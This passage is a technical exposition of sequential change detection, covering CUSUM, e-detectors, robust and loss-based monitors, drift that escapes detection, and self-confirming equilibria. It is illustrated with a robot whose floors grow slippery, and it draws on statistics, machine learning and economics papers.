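If the robot's run has no planned end, a fixed $\gamma$ can't keep that chance small forever. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) notes that a monitor can keep it below $\alpha$ by giving the bets initial stakes that sum to at most one, as in Liu and colleagues' conformal test. With the stakes from that test, a bet that starts after a million dry steps has less than four billionths of a unit and would need about 156 steps on the wet floor to reach 100.

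In October 2026, Liu and colleagues proved that every monitor with a limited chance of ever raising a false alarm must pay a price of this kind. Suppose a monitor detects a change within $d$ steps, with probability at least $q$, whenever the change comes between steps $t$ and $2t$. Divide that stretch into about $t/d$ windows of $d$ steps each. If nothing changes, the false-alarm probabilities of the windows add up to at most $\alpha$, so at least one window has a probability of at most about $\alpha d/t$. But if the change comes at the start of that window, the monitor must raise an alarm within it with probability at least $q$. Only the $d$ new observations can make the difference, and together they provide a divergence of $dD$. Therefore, approximately,

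$$dD\ \ge\ q\,\ln\frac{t}{\alpha d}-\ln2 .$$

The window length $d$ must grow with the logarithm of $t$, even for a monitor that knows both distributions exactly. Their lower bound on the average delay is about a quarter of $\ln(t/\alpha)/D$ when $\alpha$ is small. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas close the gap left by the factor of a quarter for late changes, showing that the best possible delay is asymptotically the logarithm of the change time divided by $D$, with a constant of exactly 1.

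The extra delay is modest because a logarithm grows slowly. For the robot, a change that comes ten times later takes about 15 more steps to detect. The choice between the two guarantees depends more on the consequences of a false alarm. One every few weeks is tolerable if the robot only stops for a check, but a monitor that permanently retires a policy should rarely or never be wrong.

### When the permitted models form a set

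CUSUM compares two distributions, but the uncertainty set contains many, and the distribution after the change is usually unknown. Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn (2009), in *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection*, allow a set of distributions before the change and another after it. If the two sets meet a certain condition, they contain a least favourable pair, one distribution from each, and a CUSUM built for that pair has the smallest worst-case delay.

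The condition concerns the score $\ell(x)$ computed from the pair. Of all the distributions permitted before the change, the least favourable one must make high scores most likely, and of all those possible after it, the least favourable one must make high scores least likely. The robot's slip chances satisfy this because a slip raises the score. The hardest permitted floor therefore has a slip chance of 0.10, and if the designers want to detect slip chances of 0.30 or more, the hardest wet floor has exactly 0.30. This makes the robust CUSUM the one already described. It adds little delay when the floor is worse than expected. At a slip chance of 0.40, the delay is about 32 steps, compared with 30 for a CUSUM built for 0.40.

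For richer observations, such a pair may not exist or may be hard to find. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (Moushegian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital monitor meant to detect when a patient's heart rate becomes unstable. Resting heart rates differ between patients, so a monitor built for one typical rate raises early false alarms for some patients and reacts late for others. The paper's method works with models that give probabilities only up to an unknown constant factor. It uses the slopes of the log densities, which don't depend on that constant, and looks for the pair that is closest by a measure based on those slopes. The two sets must be convex and must not overlap.

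E-detectors don't need a least favourable pair. An e-detector for the set $\mathcal P$ is a non-negative process $M_n$, computed from the observations so far, that satisfies

$$\mathbb E_P[M_\tau]\ \le\ \mathbb E_P[\tau]$$

for every model $P$ in the set and every stopping time $\tau$. If the monitor raises an alarm when $M_n$ reaches $\gamma$, then $M_\tau\ge\gamma$ at the alarm, so the average run length is at least $\gamma$ under every model in the set.

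Shin and colleagues build e-detectors from e-processes. At every step a new gambler arrives with one unit of money and starts betting against the set. After $\tau$ steps the gamblers have brought in $\tau$ units, and if the set contains the truth, their expected total wealth is no larger than that. The monitor can use either the total wealth or the largest single fortune. If the multiplier at step $n$ is $L_n$ for every gambler, the total follows

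$$M_n=L_n\,(M_{n-1}+1),$$

which is the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, and the largest fortune follows $M_n=L_n\max\{M_{n-1},1\}$, which is CUSUM without the logarithm. For the robot, $L_n$ is the multiplier of the earlier bet on 0.30. The total is never smaller than the largest fortune, so with the same threshold it never raises the alarm later. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the total when the designer cannot compute a sharper threshold. With a threshold of 10,000, the robot's mean time to a false alarm is roughly 15,000 steps for the total, much closer to the target than CUSUM's 140,000.

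The average multiplier is at most 1 for every slip chance up to 0.10, so the dry floor's slip chance may vary from step to step within the interval. This monitor therefore tests the step-by-step set. To test the fixed-model set, it could start a universal-inference bet at every step, but it would also have to update every earlier bet, so each step would take longer than the last.

Shin and colleagues applied their e-detector to the Cleveland Cavaliers' NBA results. The set contained every process in which the team's average points difference per game was $-1$ or lower, and they wanted to detect a rise above $+1$. They assumed only that no game ended with a difference of more than 80 points. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the e-detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

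*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) covers a different case, where the distributions before and after the change are both unknown and belong to the same class. Like a conformal test, a monitor designed for this case could react to changes that the pessimistic policy already allows for.

How fast an e-detector reacts depends on its bets. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas construct an example in which the delay of an earlier conformal version of CUSUM grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt\gamma$. The delay of their own version grows logarithmically in $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is a million, $\sqrt\gamma$ is 1,000 and $\ln\gamma$ is about 14.

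### Correct alarms about harmless errors

A correct alarm can still be useless, because hardly any uncertainty set contains the exact truth. An interval for the chance of slipping at each step might, but if the set uses Gaussian models for the length of each step, real steps will not fit any of them exactly. A test that detects every distribution outside the set with probability 1 will eventually reject such a set, however small the error.

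Suppose the floor's slip chance is 0.11. The robot loses 2.2 points per crossing on the floor instead of the guaranteed 2, but it would lose 4 on the carpet. If an alarm correctly rejects the uncertainty set and sends the robot to the carpet, the robot loses 1.8 more points per crossing than it would have on the floor.

Making false alarms rarer doesn't help. A CUSUM built to detect a slip chance of 0.11 needs about 17,000 steps when $\gamma$ is 10,000, so false alarms may well come first. When $\gamma$ is a million, it needs about 26,000 steps, and nearly every alarm on a floor with that slip chance is correct but useless.

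#### A margin around the set

One remedy is to plan with the original set but test a larger one. The robot could still plan for slip chances up to 0.10 and raise an alarm only when the evidence contradicts every slip chance up to some higher limit. At 0.20, crossing the floor costs four points on average, the same as the carpet, so an alarm at that limit would mean that the detour really is better. With one false alarm per 10,000 steps and a true slip chance of 0.30, the delays are:

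| Highest slip chance accepted | Distance to 0.30 (nats per step) | Delay (steps) | Average loss accepted per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.154 | 60 | 2 points |
| 0.15 | 0.072 | 128 | 3 points |
| 0.20 | 0.028 | 327 | 4 points |

The margin delays detection, and the original guarantee no longer holds. With a limit of 0.20, the robot may lose almost twice as much as that guarantee allowed on every crossing without triggering an alarm.

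The robust CUSUM for 0.10 and 0.30 also has a kind of margin, because its score rises on average only if the slip chance is above about 0.186. Its delay is still 60 steps, but it has no guarantee for floors with slip chances between 0.10 and 0.30. At a slip chance of 0.15, it would still raise an alarm roughly every 2,000 steps.

Choosing a margin is harder when some errors do more harm than others. Suppose the chance of falling down the stairs is one in a million per step according to the models, but is actually one in a thousand. The divergence is only 0.006 nats per step, far less than on the wet floor. But if the robot loses 1,000 points for a fall, it loses a point per step on average, more than three times its loss on the wet floor. With a margin measured in divergence, the detector could ignore the error about the stairs and flag the one about the wet floor. The designer has to set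 the margin according to the points lost from each error, which requires knowing in advance which errors matter.

#### Monitoring the loss itself

The other remedy is to stop testing the models and track the agent's losses. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas do this for classifiers. Let $R_S$ be a model's average loss on data like its training data, $R_T$ its average loss in use, and $\varepsilon$ an increase that the user can accept. Their null hypothesis is

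$$R_T\ \le\ R_S+\varepsilon .$$

The monitor computes an upper confidence bound on $R_S$ from held-out data and, after each new outcome, a lower confidence bound on $R_T$ that is valid simultaneously at all times. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than $\varepsilon$. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities. The user can also replace $R_S+\varepsilon$ with a fixed limit. For the robot, a natural limit is 0.10 points per step, the guaranteed maximum loss under its pessimistic policy. An alarm then means that this guarantee has failed, whichever model was wrong.

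In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits and set $\varepsilon$ to 10 percentage points of error. Only shifting and otherwise repositioning the digit consistently harmed the classifier, although this looks less serious to a person than blur or scribbled lines. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to CIFAR-10 photographs and tested a classifier that returns a set of possible labels. Only the thickest fog consistently made the sets miss the right label more often than the tolerance allowed.

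When the losses can drift over time, Podkopaev and Ramdas's test uses the average loss since monitoring began, so a long good period can hide a bad one. If the robot walks 10,000 steps at a slip chance of 0.05 before the floor becomes wet, its average loss doesn't exceed 0.10 until 2,500 wet steps later. They describe the same remedy as for CUSUM, which is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of them rejects. The guarantee is then a long average run length instead of a small chance of ever raising a false alarm. For another monitor of this kind, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay depends inversely on how much the change increases the average loss, so the most harmful changes are the quickest to detect.

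Loss monitoring does not respond to a floor with a slip chance of 0.01, or to clusters of slips that leave the average loss acceptable, but it gives no warning before losses occur. It also requires the monitor to observe each loss, if only after a delay, and to know an upper limit on how large a loss can be. Both requirements cause problems on the stairs. The robot takes 1,000 steps on average before its first fall, and until then its losses look normal. If a fall is a loss of 1,000 points, the monitor has to allow for losses that large, and one slip is then only a thousandth of the maximum.

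A test of the models can use observations that incur no loss. If the robot's foot lands too close to the edge of the stairs more often than any model predicts, evidence against the models can accumulate before the first fall, while a loss monitor records zero loss for each of those steps.

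## Why does slow change escape detection?

A floor can become slippery suddenly, when a pipe bursts, or gradually, as its coating wears off. A monitor can miss gradual change because the change stays smaller than the designer tuned the monitor to detect, because the monitor's reference moves along with the change, or because the agent learns so quickly that its errors disappear.

### Changes smaller than the design jump

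As long as it stays above zero, the score of the CUSUM built for a jump from 0.10 to 0.30 changes at each step, for a slip chance of $p$, by an average of

$$p\ln 3-(1-p)\ln\tfrac97\approx 1.35\,p-0.251 .$$

This is negative until $p$ passes about 0.186.

Suppose the slip chance starts at 0.10, the edge of the set, and rises by 0.001 per step. The set is wrong as soon as the rise begins, but the monitor's score gains nothing on average for the first 86 steps. After that, if slips arrive at exactly their expected frequency, the score takes another 117 steps to climb from zero to 9.21, the threshold for one false alarm per 10,000 steps. The alarm comes about 200 steps after the true slip chance left the set, compared with 60 after a sudden jump to 0.30. By then the robot has slipped about 41 times, while its models predict at most 20 slips on average. In real runs, a chance cluster of slips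 often raises the score early, so the alarm tends to come somewhat sooner.

If the rise stops at 0.18, the score never trends upward, and an alarm comes only by chance, after more than 400 steps on average. Tightening the limit on false alarms from one per 10,000 steps to one per $10^8$ doubles the delay for a jump to 0.30, but it lengthens the wait at 0.18 more than fourfold, to about 2,000 steps.

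The designer could instead tune the CUSUM for a jump to 0.18. It would then detect a lasting slip chance of 0.18 in about 310 steps, but would take 83 steps to detect a jump to 0.30.

### A reference that follows the drift

Some monitors compare new observations with recent ones instead of with a fixed set. If the reference is the average slip rate over the last $w$ steps and the slip chance rises by $r$ per step, the reference lags by about $w/2$ steps, so the slip chance stays about $rw/2$ above it. With a window of 100 steps and a rise of 0.0001 per step, the gap is 0.005. The slip chance could climb from 0.10 to 0.60 over 5,000 steps while staying within about half a percentage point of the reference. A conformal test with a growing pool has a similar weakness, because scores from the new conditions enter the pool.

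Designers accept this risk because fixed references go out of date. Tveten and Stakkeland (2025), in *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift*, monitored ship motors for overheating by comparing measured temperatures with a model's predictions. On several ships, maintenance had changed the cooling, and one motor afterwards ran about 7 degrees cooler than predicted. If that motor began to overheat, its temperature would have to rise about 7 degrees just to reach the prediction. The opposite shift would make a healthy motor look too hot.

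They injected 1,000 simulated overheating events into recorded data from 45 motors, once with the real shifts and once with the shifts reversed. One of their adaptive methods corrects the predictions by a moving average of past errors:

| Shift | Reference | False alarms | Missed events | Median detection time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooler | Fixed | 4 | 68 | 82 |
| Cooler | Adaptive | 4 | 30 | 73 |
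| Hotter | Fixed | 189 | 58 | 65 |
| Hotter | Adaptive | 4 | 95 | 72 |

When the motors ran cooler, adaptation more than halved missed events and shortened detection time, without changing the number of false alarms. When the motors ran hotter, adaptation removed nearly all false alarms but increased missed events, presumably because the uncorrected errors were already closer to the alarm threshold.

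At worst, the reference adapts to a fault and hides it. To prevent this, Tveten and Stakkeland build the reference only from errors older than a chosen lag, which should exceed the longest plausible overheating event. This works for their motors because overheating develops within hours, while they count a change as drift only if it lasts more than a day. A fault that took weeks to develop would outlast the lag and become part of the reference.

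A monitor can also keep its reference fixed until it confirms a change. Mahmood, Salehi and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management*, do this for a transmitter that predicts radio interference. Their test assumes stable conditions between confirmed changes, and they note that incremental drift violates this assumption for as long as it continues. Refitting on a sliding window mixes old and new conditions throughout the drift. Never refitting was worse. In several simulated drifts, an upper bound on interference that should have held 99 percent of the time held only 59 to 75 percent, while the predictor kept returning plausible numbers.

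Resetting the reference after each confirmed change suits a transmitter, which mainly needs accurate predictions. A robot with a worst-case guarantee must also check whether the new conditions are still in its original uncertainty set, and comparing them with the latest reference can't show that.

### A learner that erases its own errors

If an agent keeps learning, its prediction errors may return to normal before a monitor has counted enough of them to raise an alarm. Suppose the slip chance jumps from 0.10 to 0.30 and the robot's estimate closes 5 percent of the remaining gap at each step. The expected excess of slips over predictions is 0.20 on the first step and shrinks by 5 percent each step after that, so the total never exceeds $0.20/0.05=4$ slips, however long the robot walks. A monitor that requires a larger excess will raise an alarm only by chance.

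Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, measured this effect with an adaptive random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees (ten in their experiments). Each tree keeps learning from new examples and has its own change detector, which replaces the tree when the tree's errors rise. Outside the forest, a CUSUM adds up errors above the normal rate. The main experiments used simulated data in which the correct classification rule changed suddenly. The change raised the error rate by 2 to 50 percentage points, with 100 runs for each size.

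With an alarm threshold of 50, the CUSUM detected fewer than 1 percent of changes of any size. With a threshold of 25, it detected none below 11 points, 92 percent near 33 points and only 4 percent at 50 points. Large changes were harder to detect because the forest relearned faster after them. The CUSUM's peak score averaged about 33 for changes of 19 to 25 points, but 19 for a change of 50 points. A threshold of 8 gave reliable detection above 15 points, but it produced far too many false alarms once the data contained noise.

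To find out which part of the learning was responsible, Minato and colleagues replayed the same data with parts of the learning switched off. Ordinary learning in the trees that stayed in place accounted for 98.6 percent of the error reduction, and the first tree replacement for only 0.7 percent. Yet that replacement greatly reduced detection. With a threshold of 50 and a change of 33 points, the CUSUM detected 49 of 100 changes when the forest could not replace trees, 18 when it could replace one, and none when it could replace them freely.

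In simulated financial data, a related cumulative test detected 932 of 1,080 changes when it monitored a single non-adaptive tree, but none when it monitored the adaptive forest. ADWIN, which compares average errors in the older and newer parts of a window, detected 1,063 with the adaptive forest. The problem therefore depends on combining a fast learner with a monitor that has to accumulate errors.

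Minato and colleagues leave gradual drift for future work, although the changes in the financial data took 100 to 1,000 steps. The robot example suggests that slow drift is harder to detect. If the slip chance rises by 0.0001 per step, an estimate that closes 5 percent of the gap at each step stays only about 0.002 behind the true value. The CUSUM in the main experiments ignored average excesses below 0.01, so such a drift would not raise its total on average.

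This failure affects monitors that track the agent's current prediction errors. The robot still slips on 30 percent of its steps after it has learned to predict the slips, so a monitor that compares the slips with the original interval keeps accumulating evidence against that interval.

### Sudden and gradual changes in experiments

Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020), in *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers*, fed a neural network batches of 16 images and switched from one kind of image to another, such as from animals to plants. They measured how far the network's internal features were from those of its training images, and applied a sequential test with controlled false alarms. The test needed about seven batches to detect a sudden switch. When the new images replaced the old ones linearly over about 20 batches, it needed 18 to 20, by which time nearly all the images were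 new. A sliding-window test detected the gradual change in 13 to 14 batches on average, but it raised false alarms for several of the 15 pairs of image kinds, while the sequential test raised none.

Gradual change is also harder to detect in more recent benchmarks. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, inserted artificial changes into seven real datasets and tested 14 detectors. Most detectors scored lower on gradual changes than on sudden ones, even though any alarm during the transition counted as correct. Tuning each detector on six datasets and testing it on the seventh improved most detectors, with larger gains for sudden changes.

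In that benchmark, "gradual" means that each observation comes from either the old or the new conditions, and the share from the new conditions rises over time. For a single slip-or-no-slip observation, this is equivalent to a slowly rising slip chance, because mixing floors with slip chances of 0.10 and 0.30 gives a chance in between. For richer observations, such as images, a mixture differs from a continuous change, and Cerqueira and colleagues did not test continuous change. They also shuffled the original data, which removed any natural cycles that a detector might mistake for drift.

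In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026), ten detectors with default settings also mostly did worst on gradual changes. On one gradual stream, the detector DDM missed 40 percent of changes when it monitored a non-adaptive tree and 80 percent when it monitored an adaptive one. It looks like the adaptive tree erased the errors DDM needed, but a CUSUM detector missed 40 percent with the non-adaptive tree and only 30 percent with the adaptive one. DDM also raised a false alarm about every 1,400 observations with the non-adaptive tree, so some of its detections there may have been chance.

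### Countermeasures and their price

Freezing the reference keeps slow drift from shifting the baseline for comparison. When Minato and colleagues tested a static forest without internal change detectors, the monitor missed none of the large changes. But after the largest change, the static forest's accuracy was about 74.5 percent, compared with 98.5 percent for the adaptive one. The robot can avoid this loss of accuracy by acting on an updated model and keeping an untouched copy of its original set for the test. Freezing the reference doesn't help detect a rise that stops at 0.18, though, and a harmless permanent change can cause repeated alarms, as it did with the ship motors.

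Running several detectors with different settings can cover more sizes of change. Suppose the robot runs one CUSUM for 0.18 and another for 0.30, and doubles the threshold on the likelihood ratio for each to keep the overall limit of one false alarm per 10,000 steps. It then detects a change to 0.18 after about 336 steps and a change to 0.30 after about 64. A third CUSUM for 0.12 would need about 4,900 steps, so very small changes would still go undetected for a long time. Starting a Krichevsky-Trofimov bet at every step avoids having to choose sizes, but it takes about 420 steps to detect a change to 0.18 and needs more computation.

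Detection thresholds also need tuning. Tveten and Stakkeland ran their detectors on past data without drifts or faults and set the thresholds to allow five false alarms, about one per 11 years of motor operation. If such data already contain a slow drift, the threshold will be too high. When the agent adapts, its errors disappear, so the threshold must be low enough for the score to reach it before then. Minato and colleagues simulated changes of different sizes and looked for thresholds that the score would pass in 95 percent of runs. For changes of 20 to 40 points, the highest such threshold was about 22. For changes below 12 points, no threshold both detected them reliably and met the limit on false alarms.

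A trend test looks for a steady rise instead of a high level. If the robot fits a straight line to its slips over $n$ steps, the standard error of the slope is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{12\,\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n^3}},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average slip chance. Starting from 0.10, a rise of 0.001 per step reaches three standard errors after about 260 steps, and a rise of 0.0001 after about 1,100. These figures are for a single check, and checking repeatedly requires a higher threshold. The test also loses its signal when the rise stops, since a floor that stays at 0.18 has no trend.

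A cap on total movement lets the reference adapt only up to a fixed distance from the original set. Tveten and Stakkeland suggest capping their correction but did not test it. With a cap at 0.10, the robot's reference could follow the floor's changes only within the interval. Raising an alarm whenever the estimated slip rate passes the cap would be too sensitive, because if the true slip chance is 0.10, the estimate from a 100-step window exceeds 0.10 about 42 percent of the time. A cap of 0.15 reduces this to 4 percent but permits an average loss of three points per crossing instead of two. A sequential test of whether the slip chance has passed the cap controls false alarms but still takes a long time to detect small excesses.

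Several of these measures can fail under normal variation. Suppose mopping each morning raises the slip chance from 0.05 to 0.10 over 5,000 steps, and the floor then dries. The rise is nearly four standard errors, so a trend test would probably raise an alarm even though the true slip chance never leaves the set. If the slip chance peaked at 0.12, a frozen test for small changes could correctly reject the set even though the floor would still be much better than the carpet.

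During the rise, the slips alone can't show whether the floor will dry again or keep getting worse. The monitor can wait, which delays the alarm if the floor is deteriorating, or it can compare each morning with earlier ones. Comparing mornings requires records of several normal ones. If the monitor keeps updating those records, a floor that gets slightly worse every day will gradually change what counts as normal.

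## Which errors does a cautious agent never see?

A slowly deteriorating floor affects the robot's records because the robot keeps walking on it. Other errors concern places where the robot never goes or actions it never takes. Suppose the robot works in a hall where its slip chance is 0.07, inside its models' interval of 0.05 to 0.10. If anything goes wrong, its fallback is to leave by a ramp. The robot has never walked on the ramp, and its models use the same interval there, but the ramp has a smooth coating and its true slip chance is 0.50.

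### Evidence depends on where the agent goes

The distance to the set is the smallest divergence from the truth to any model in it, with each state-action pair weighted by how often the agent's policy visits it. A step on the ramp would add 0.51 nats on average, more than three times as much as a step on the wet floor. But the robot spends no time on the ramp, so the ramp's weight is zero. The true slip chance in the hall is in the set, so the distance is zero too. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, use the same weighted divergence to study learning agents and prove that it is zero for a model exactly when the model is right at every state-action pair with positive weight.

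A better test cannot solve this problem. One model in the set gives slip chances of 0.07 in the hall and 0.10 on the ramp. As long as the robot stays in the hall, every possible run has the same probability under this model as in the real building. A valid monitor raises an alarm with probability at most $\alpha$ if the model is true, so it also does so with probability at most $\alpha$ in the real building, however long the run.

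### Beliefs that shape their own evidence

The economics paper *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) defines a resting point for an agent that learns from the results of its own choices and whose models may all be wrong. At this point, the agent's policy is the best one given its belief, and its belief assigns probability only to the models with the smallest weighted divergence from the truth. The definition is deliberately circular. The agent's choices determine the weights, the weights determine which models fit best, and the belief in those models determines the choices. The version for Markov decision processes adds a third condition, that the weights are the long-run shares of time that the policy produces in the true environment.

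Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one such equilibrium exists if there are finitely many states and actions and the set of models meets some regularity conditions. One of these conditions is that some model gives positive probability to everything that can happen, which rules out logical contradictions. They also show that if a sufficiently impatient agent's behaviour settles, it settles at an equilibrium. For a patient agent, they need the extra condition that once its behaviour has settled, the agent no longer expects any observation to change its belief. Behaviour may never settle.

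Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives an example that one can check by hand. Half of a researcher's projects get a favourable first reaction. If the researcher works hard, a journal accepts the paper with probability 2/3 after a favourable reaction and 1/3 after an unfavourable one. Without hard work, the journal always rejects it. The researcher gains one point for an acceptance, loses one point for a rejection after hard work, and scores zero for a rejection without hard work.

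The researcher considers only two models. The first puts the two chances of success at 3/4 and 1/2, so it overrates hard work. The second gives a paper a 10 percent chance of success even without hard work. If the researcher works hard only after favourable reactions, the weighted divergence is 0.0087 nats per project for the first model and 0.053 for the second, so the researcher's beliefs converge on the first. Under that model, hard work after an unfavourable reaction has an average payoff of exactly zero, so the researcher has no reason to change the policy that led to this belief.

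The researcher never tests the first model's larger error. Hard work after an unfavourable reaction would produce 0.057 nats of evidence each time, compared with 0.017 after a favourable one. A monitor could eventually detect the smaller error, but with $\alpha=0.01$ it would need at least about 530 projects on average.

A belief can also make the evidence against it scarcer. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker tends to lose her job in bad times, when new offers are also rare, but she assumes that the chance of an offer is constant. Her wait for the next offer is a fair sample after she turns one down, but is likely to fall in a bad period after she is dismissed. As she becomes more pessimistic, she accepts lower wages and turns down fewer offers, so more of her evidence comes from bad periods. She ends up accepting wages that are too low. A monitor that compared offer rates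 after refusals and after dismissals would find a difference that no single rate can explain. Her belief is stable because her models don't distinguish between the two cases.

### When better models cannot win

Some stable errors leave no evidence at all. Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, describes a worker whose output is

$$\text{output}=(\text{effort}+\text{ability})\times\text{return}+\text{noise},$$

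where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The true ability is 1 and the true return is 2. The worker is sure that his ability is 3 and considers returns of 1, 2 and 3. He chooses an effort level $a$ from 0 to 3, which costs him $a^2/2$ points. If he believes that the return is 1, the averages are:

| Effort | Predicted output | True output | Predicted payoff | True payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
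| 0 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The agent chooses an effort of 1 because it has the highest predicted payoff. It is also the only effort level at which his prediction is exactly right. He blames a poor environment for results caused by his own ability, and he loses half a point per period compared with an effort of 2. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which an agent's predictions are correct for every action he takes.

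Ba then gives the agent a rival model. The agent switches to the rival once it assigns the observed data a probability that is higher than the current model's by some factor, say 20, and it can switch back by the same rule. A model survives if, with positive probability, the agent eventually keeps it for good. Ba proves that a wrong model can survive against every possible rival if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium in which an agent using only that model has a positive chance of staying. Even a rival that contains the exact truth may fail to replace such a model.

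The proof uses Ville's inequality, which limits false alarms in betting tests. In the equilibrium, the wrong model's predictions match the truth's, so a rival is in effect betting against the truth and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching a ratio of 20. With a threshold of 20, the agent's starting belief must give at least 5 percent of its weight to the parameter values that support such equilibria, or someone could construct a rival that prevents the model from surviving.

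In another version of the example, the worker also receives regular performance reviews that depend on his true ability but not on his effort. The reviews keep contradicting his estimate of his ability whatever he does, so the self-confirming equilibrium disappears. For the robot, a friction sensor on the ramp or reports from another robot that uses the ramp could provide similar evidence.

### Data that the agent ignores

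An agent can also miss an error when it has the data needed to detect it. Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, study people who pay attention only to what their own model treats as useful. They separate inattention from missing data by assuming that a person can observe the payoffs of all available choices, including those not taken.

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues give the example of a patient who takes a useless cold medicine. She is wrongly sure that she rarely recovers quickly without it, but unsure how quickly she recovers with it, so she tracks her recovery only when she takes it. Her untreated colds would show her the mistake, but her model gives her no reason to track them. If she had also been unsure about those colds, she would have tracked them and found the mistake. The researchers suggest that this is one reason a newcomer,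 who has more to learn, may catch errors that experienced people miss.

They also find that overlooking a real distinction tends to be a more stable error than drawing a needless one. A robot that keeps separate slip counts for rubber and tile will notice if the two rates are the same. A robot that ignores floor type never computes the two rates, even if its camera records every step. A monitor that uses only the variables in the robot's models will also miss any difference between them.

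Correcting this kind of error requires no risky action, since a separate monitor can analyse the stored data in more detail. But the monitor could add any number of variables, and splitting the data into more accounts delays detection in each. Better analysis also can't help with the ramp, because the robot has no data about it.

### Are unseen errors harmless?

It is tempting to reply that an error about a place the robot never visits can't hurt it. For a fixed policy, this is correct. The return depends only on the transition probabilities at the pairs that the policy reaches. If some model $P$ in the set is right about all of them, then

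$$R(\pi,P^*)=R(\pi,P)\ \ge\ \min_{P'\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P'),$$

so the pessimistic guarantee holds even though the true environment is outside the set. In the hall, the robot loses 1.4 points per 20 steps on average and the guarantee allows two, whatever the ramp is like.

This protection ends when the policy changes. Suppose the owner moves the robot's workplace to the far end of the ramp. The ramp is 20 steps long, so the robot's planner predicts a loss of at most two points on it, compared with four on a carpeted detour. It chooses the ramp, and the robot loses ten points on average. A planner is more likely than chance to pick such a route, because overoptimistic models make a bad route look good.

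A change in rewards can have the same effect. If acceptance after hard work became worth 1.5 points to Liang's researcher, the preferred model would predict an average gain of 0.25 points from hard work after an unfavourable reaction, when the true average is a loss of 0.17. The researcher would start to collect evidence about the larger error only by mistakenly working hard after such a reaction.

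The environment can also push the agent off its usual path. For example, a crowd might force the robot out of the hall and onto the ramp. If every model rules out such a push, the first one logically contradicts them all and the monitor can raise an alarm immediately, but the robot will already be on the ramp.

The fallback is the most troublesome case, because an alarm can send the robot onto untested ground. Suppose a pipe bursts and the slip chance in the hall rises to 0.30. The monitor correctly raises an alarm and the robot leaves by the ramp, where it slips ten times on average, compared with six if it had taken another 20 steps in the wet hall.

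The contradiction in the hall doesn't give the robot a better model of the ramp. If the models in the set have a separate slip chance for each place, the alarm doesn't change the predictions for the ramp. If they have a single slip chance for the whole building, the alarm rules out every model and leaves the robot with no prediction for the ramp. Water from the same pipe may also have reached the ramp.

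A monitor that starts a separate bet on the ramp would typically reach 100 after six slips in 12 steps. The robot then has eight slippery steps ahead and 12 behind, so turning back would be worse than going on.

### Probing on purpose

The robot could instead practice its escape when it doesn't need to escape. A single trip along the ramp would usually be long enough to reveal the error. The robot would slip about ten times on the full crossing, or six times if it stops when the alarm goes off and someone carries it back.

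An informative action must produce outcomes that no model in the set can explain together with the data already collected. For Ba's overconfident worker, an effort of 2 is informative. His closest model predicts an output of 5 and the true average is 6, so the distance is 0.5 nats per period. With $\alpha=0.01$, the minimum average delay is about nine periods. If he allowed the return to be any number, however, a return of 1.2 would fit the output at an effort of 2 perfectly, and he would only adjust his estimate. He would have to compare two effort levels to contradict all his models. If he split his time equally between 1 and 2, the distance would be 0.098 nats per period and the minimum average delay about 47 periods.

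Probing has a price that one can estimate in advance. If each probe loses $c$ more points on average than the usual action and provides $D$ nats, and the usual actions provide no evidence, the average cost up to the alarm is at least

$$\frac{c\,\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}.$$

On the ramp, $c$ is $0.50-0.07=0.43$ and $D$ is 0.51, so the loss is at least 3.9 points. Probing less often spreads this loss over a longer time but doesn't reduce it. If the robot takes one step in 100 on the ramp, the minimum delay grows from nine steps to about 900. The designers don't know $c$ or $D$ beforehand, because both depend on how slippery the ramp really is.

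This calculation assumes the robot can survive its probes. If one slip could send it over an edge, the probe might cause the damage the monitor is meant to prevent. The robot could test the ramp more slowly, or with a safety line attached, but walking slowly is a different action from hurrying down the ramp in an emergency and may be less likely to cause a slip. A rehearsal on a dry day gives little evidence about the ramp after a pipe has burst. If the ramp can deteriorate, the robot has to repeat the rehearsal.

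Control engineers use probes of this kind in active fault detection. A passive detector analyses signals from normal operation, while an active one adds a test input to which healthy and faulty systems respond differently. For example, a moving robot with weak brakes produces ordinary data until it tries to stop. Suppose a light press on the brake should slow the robot by 10 cm per second, but worn brakes slow it by only 5, and the standard deviation of the measurement noise is also 5. Each press provides 0.5 nats of evidence. If the response is proportional to the pressure, pressing twice as hard doubles the difference and quadruples the evidence to 2 nats. The minimum average number of presses falls from about nine to between two and three, but each press disturbs the robot's work more.

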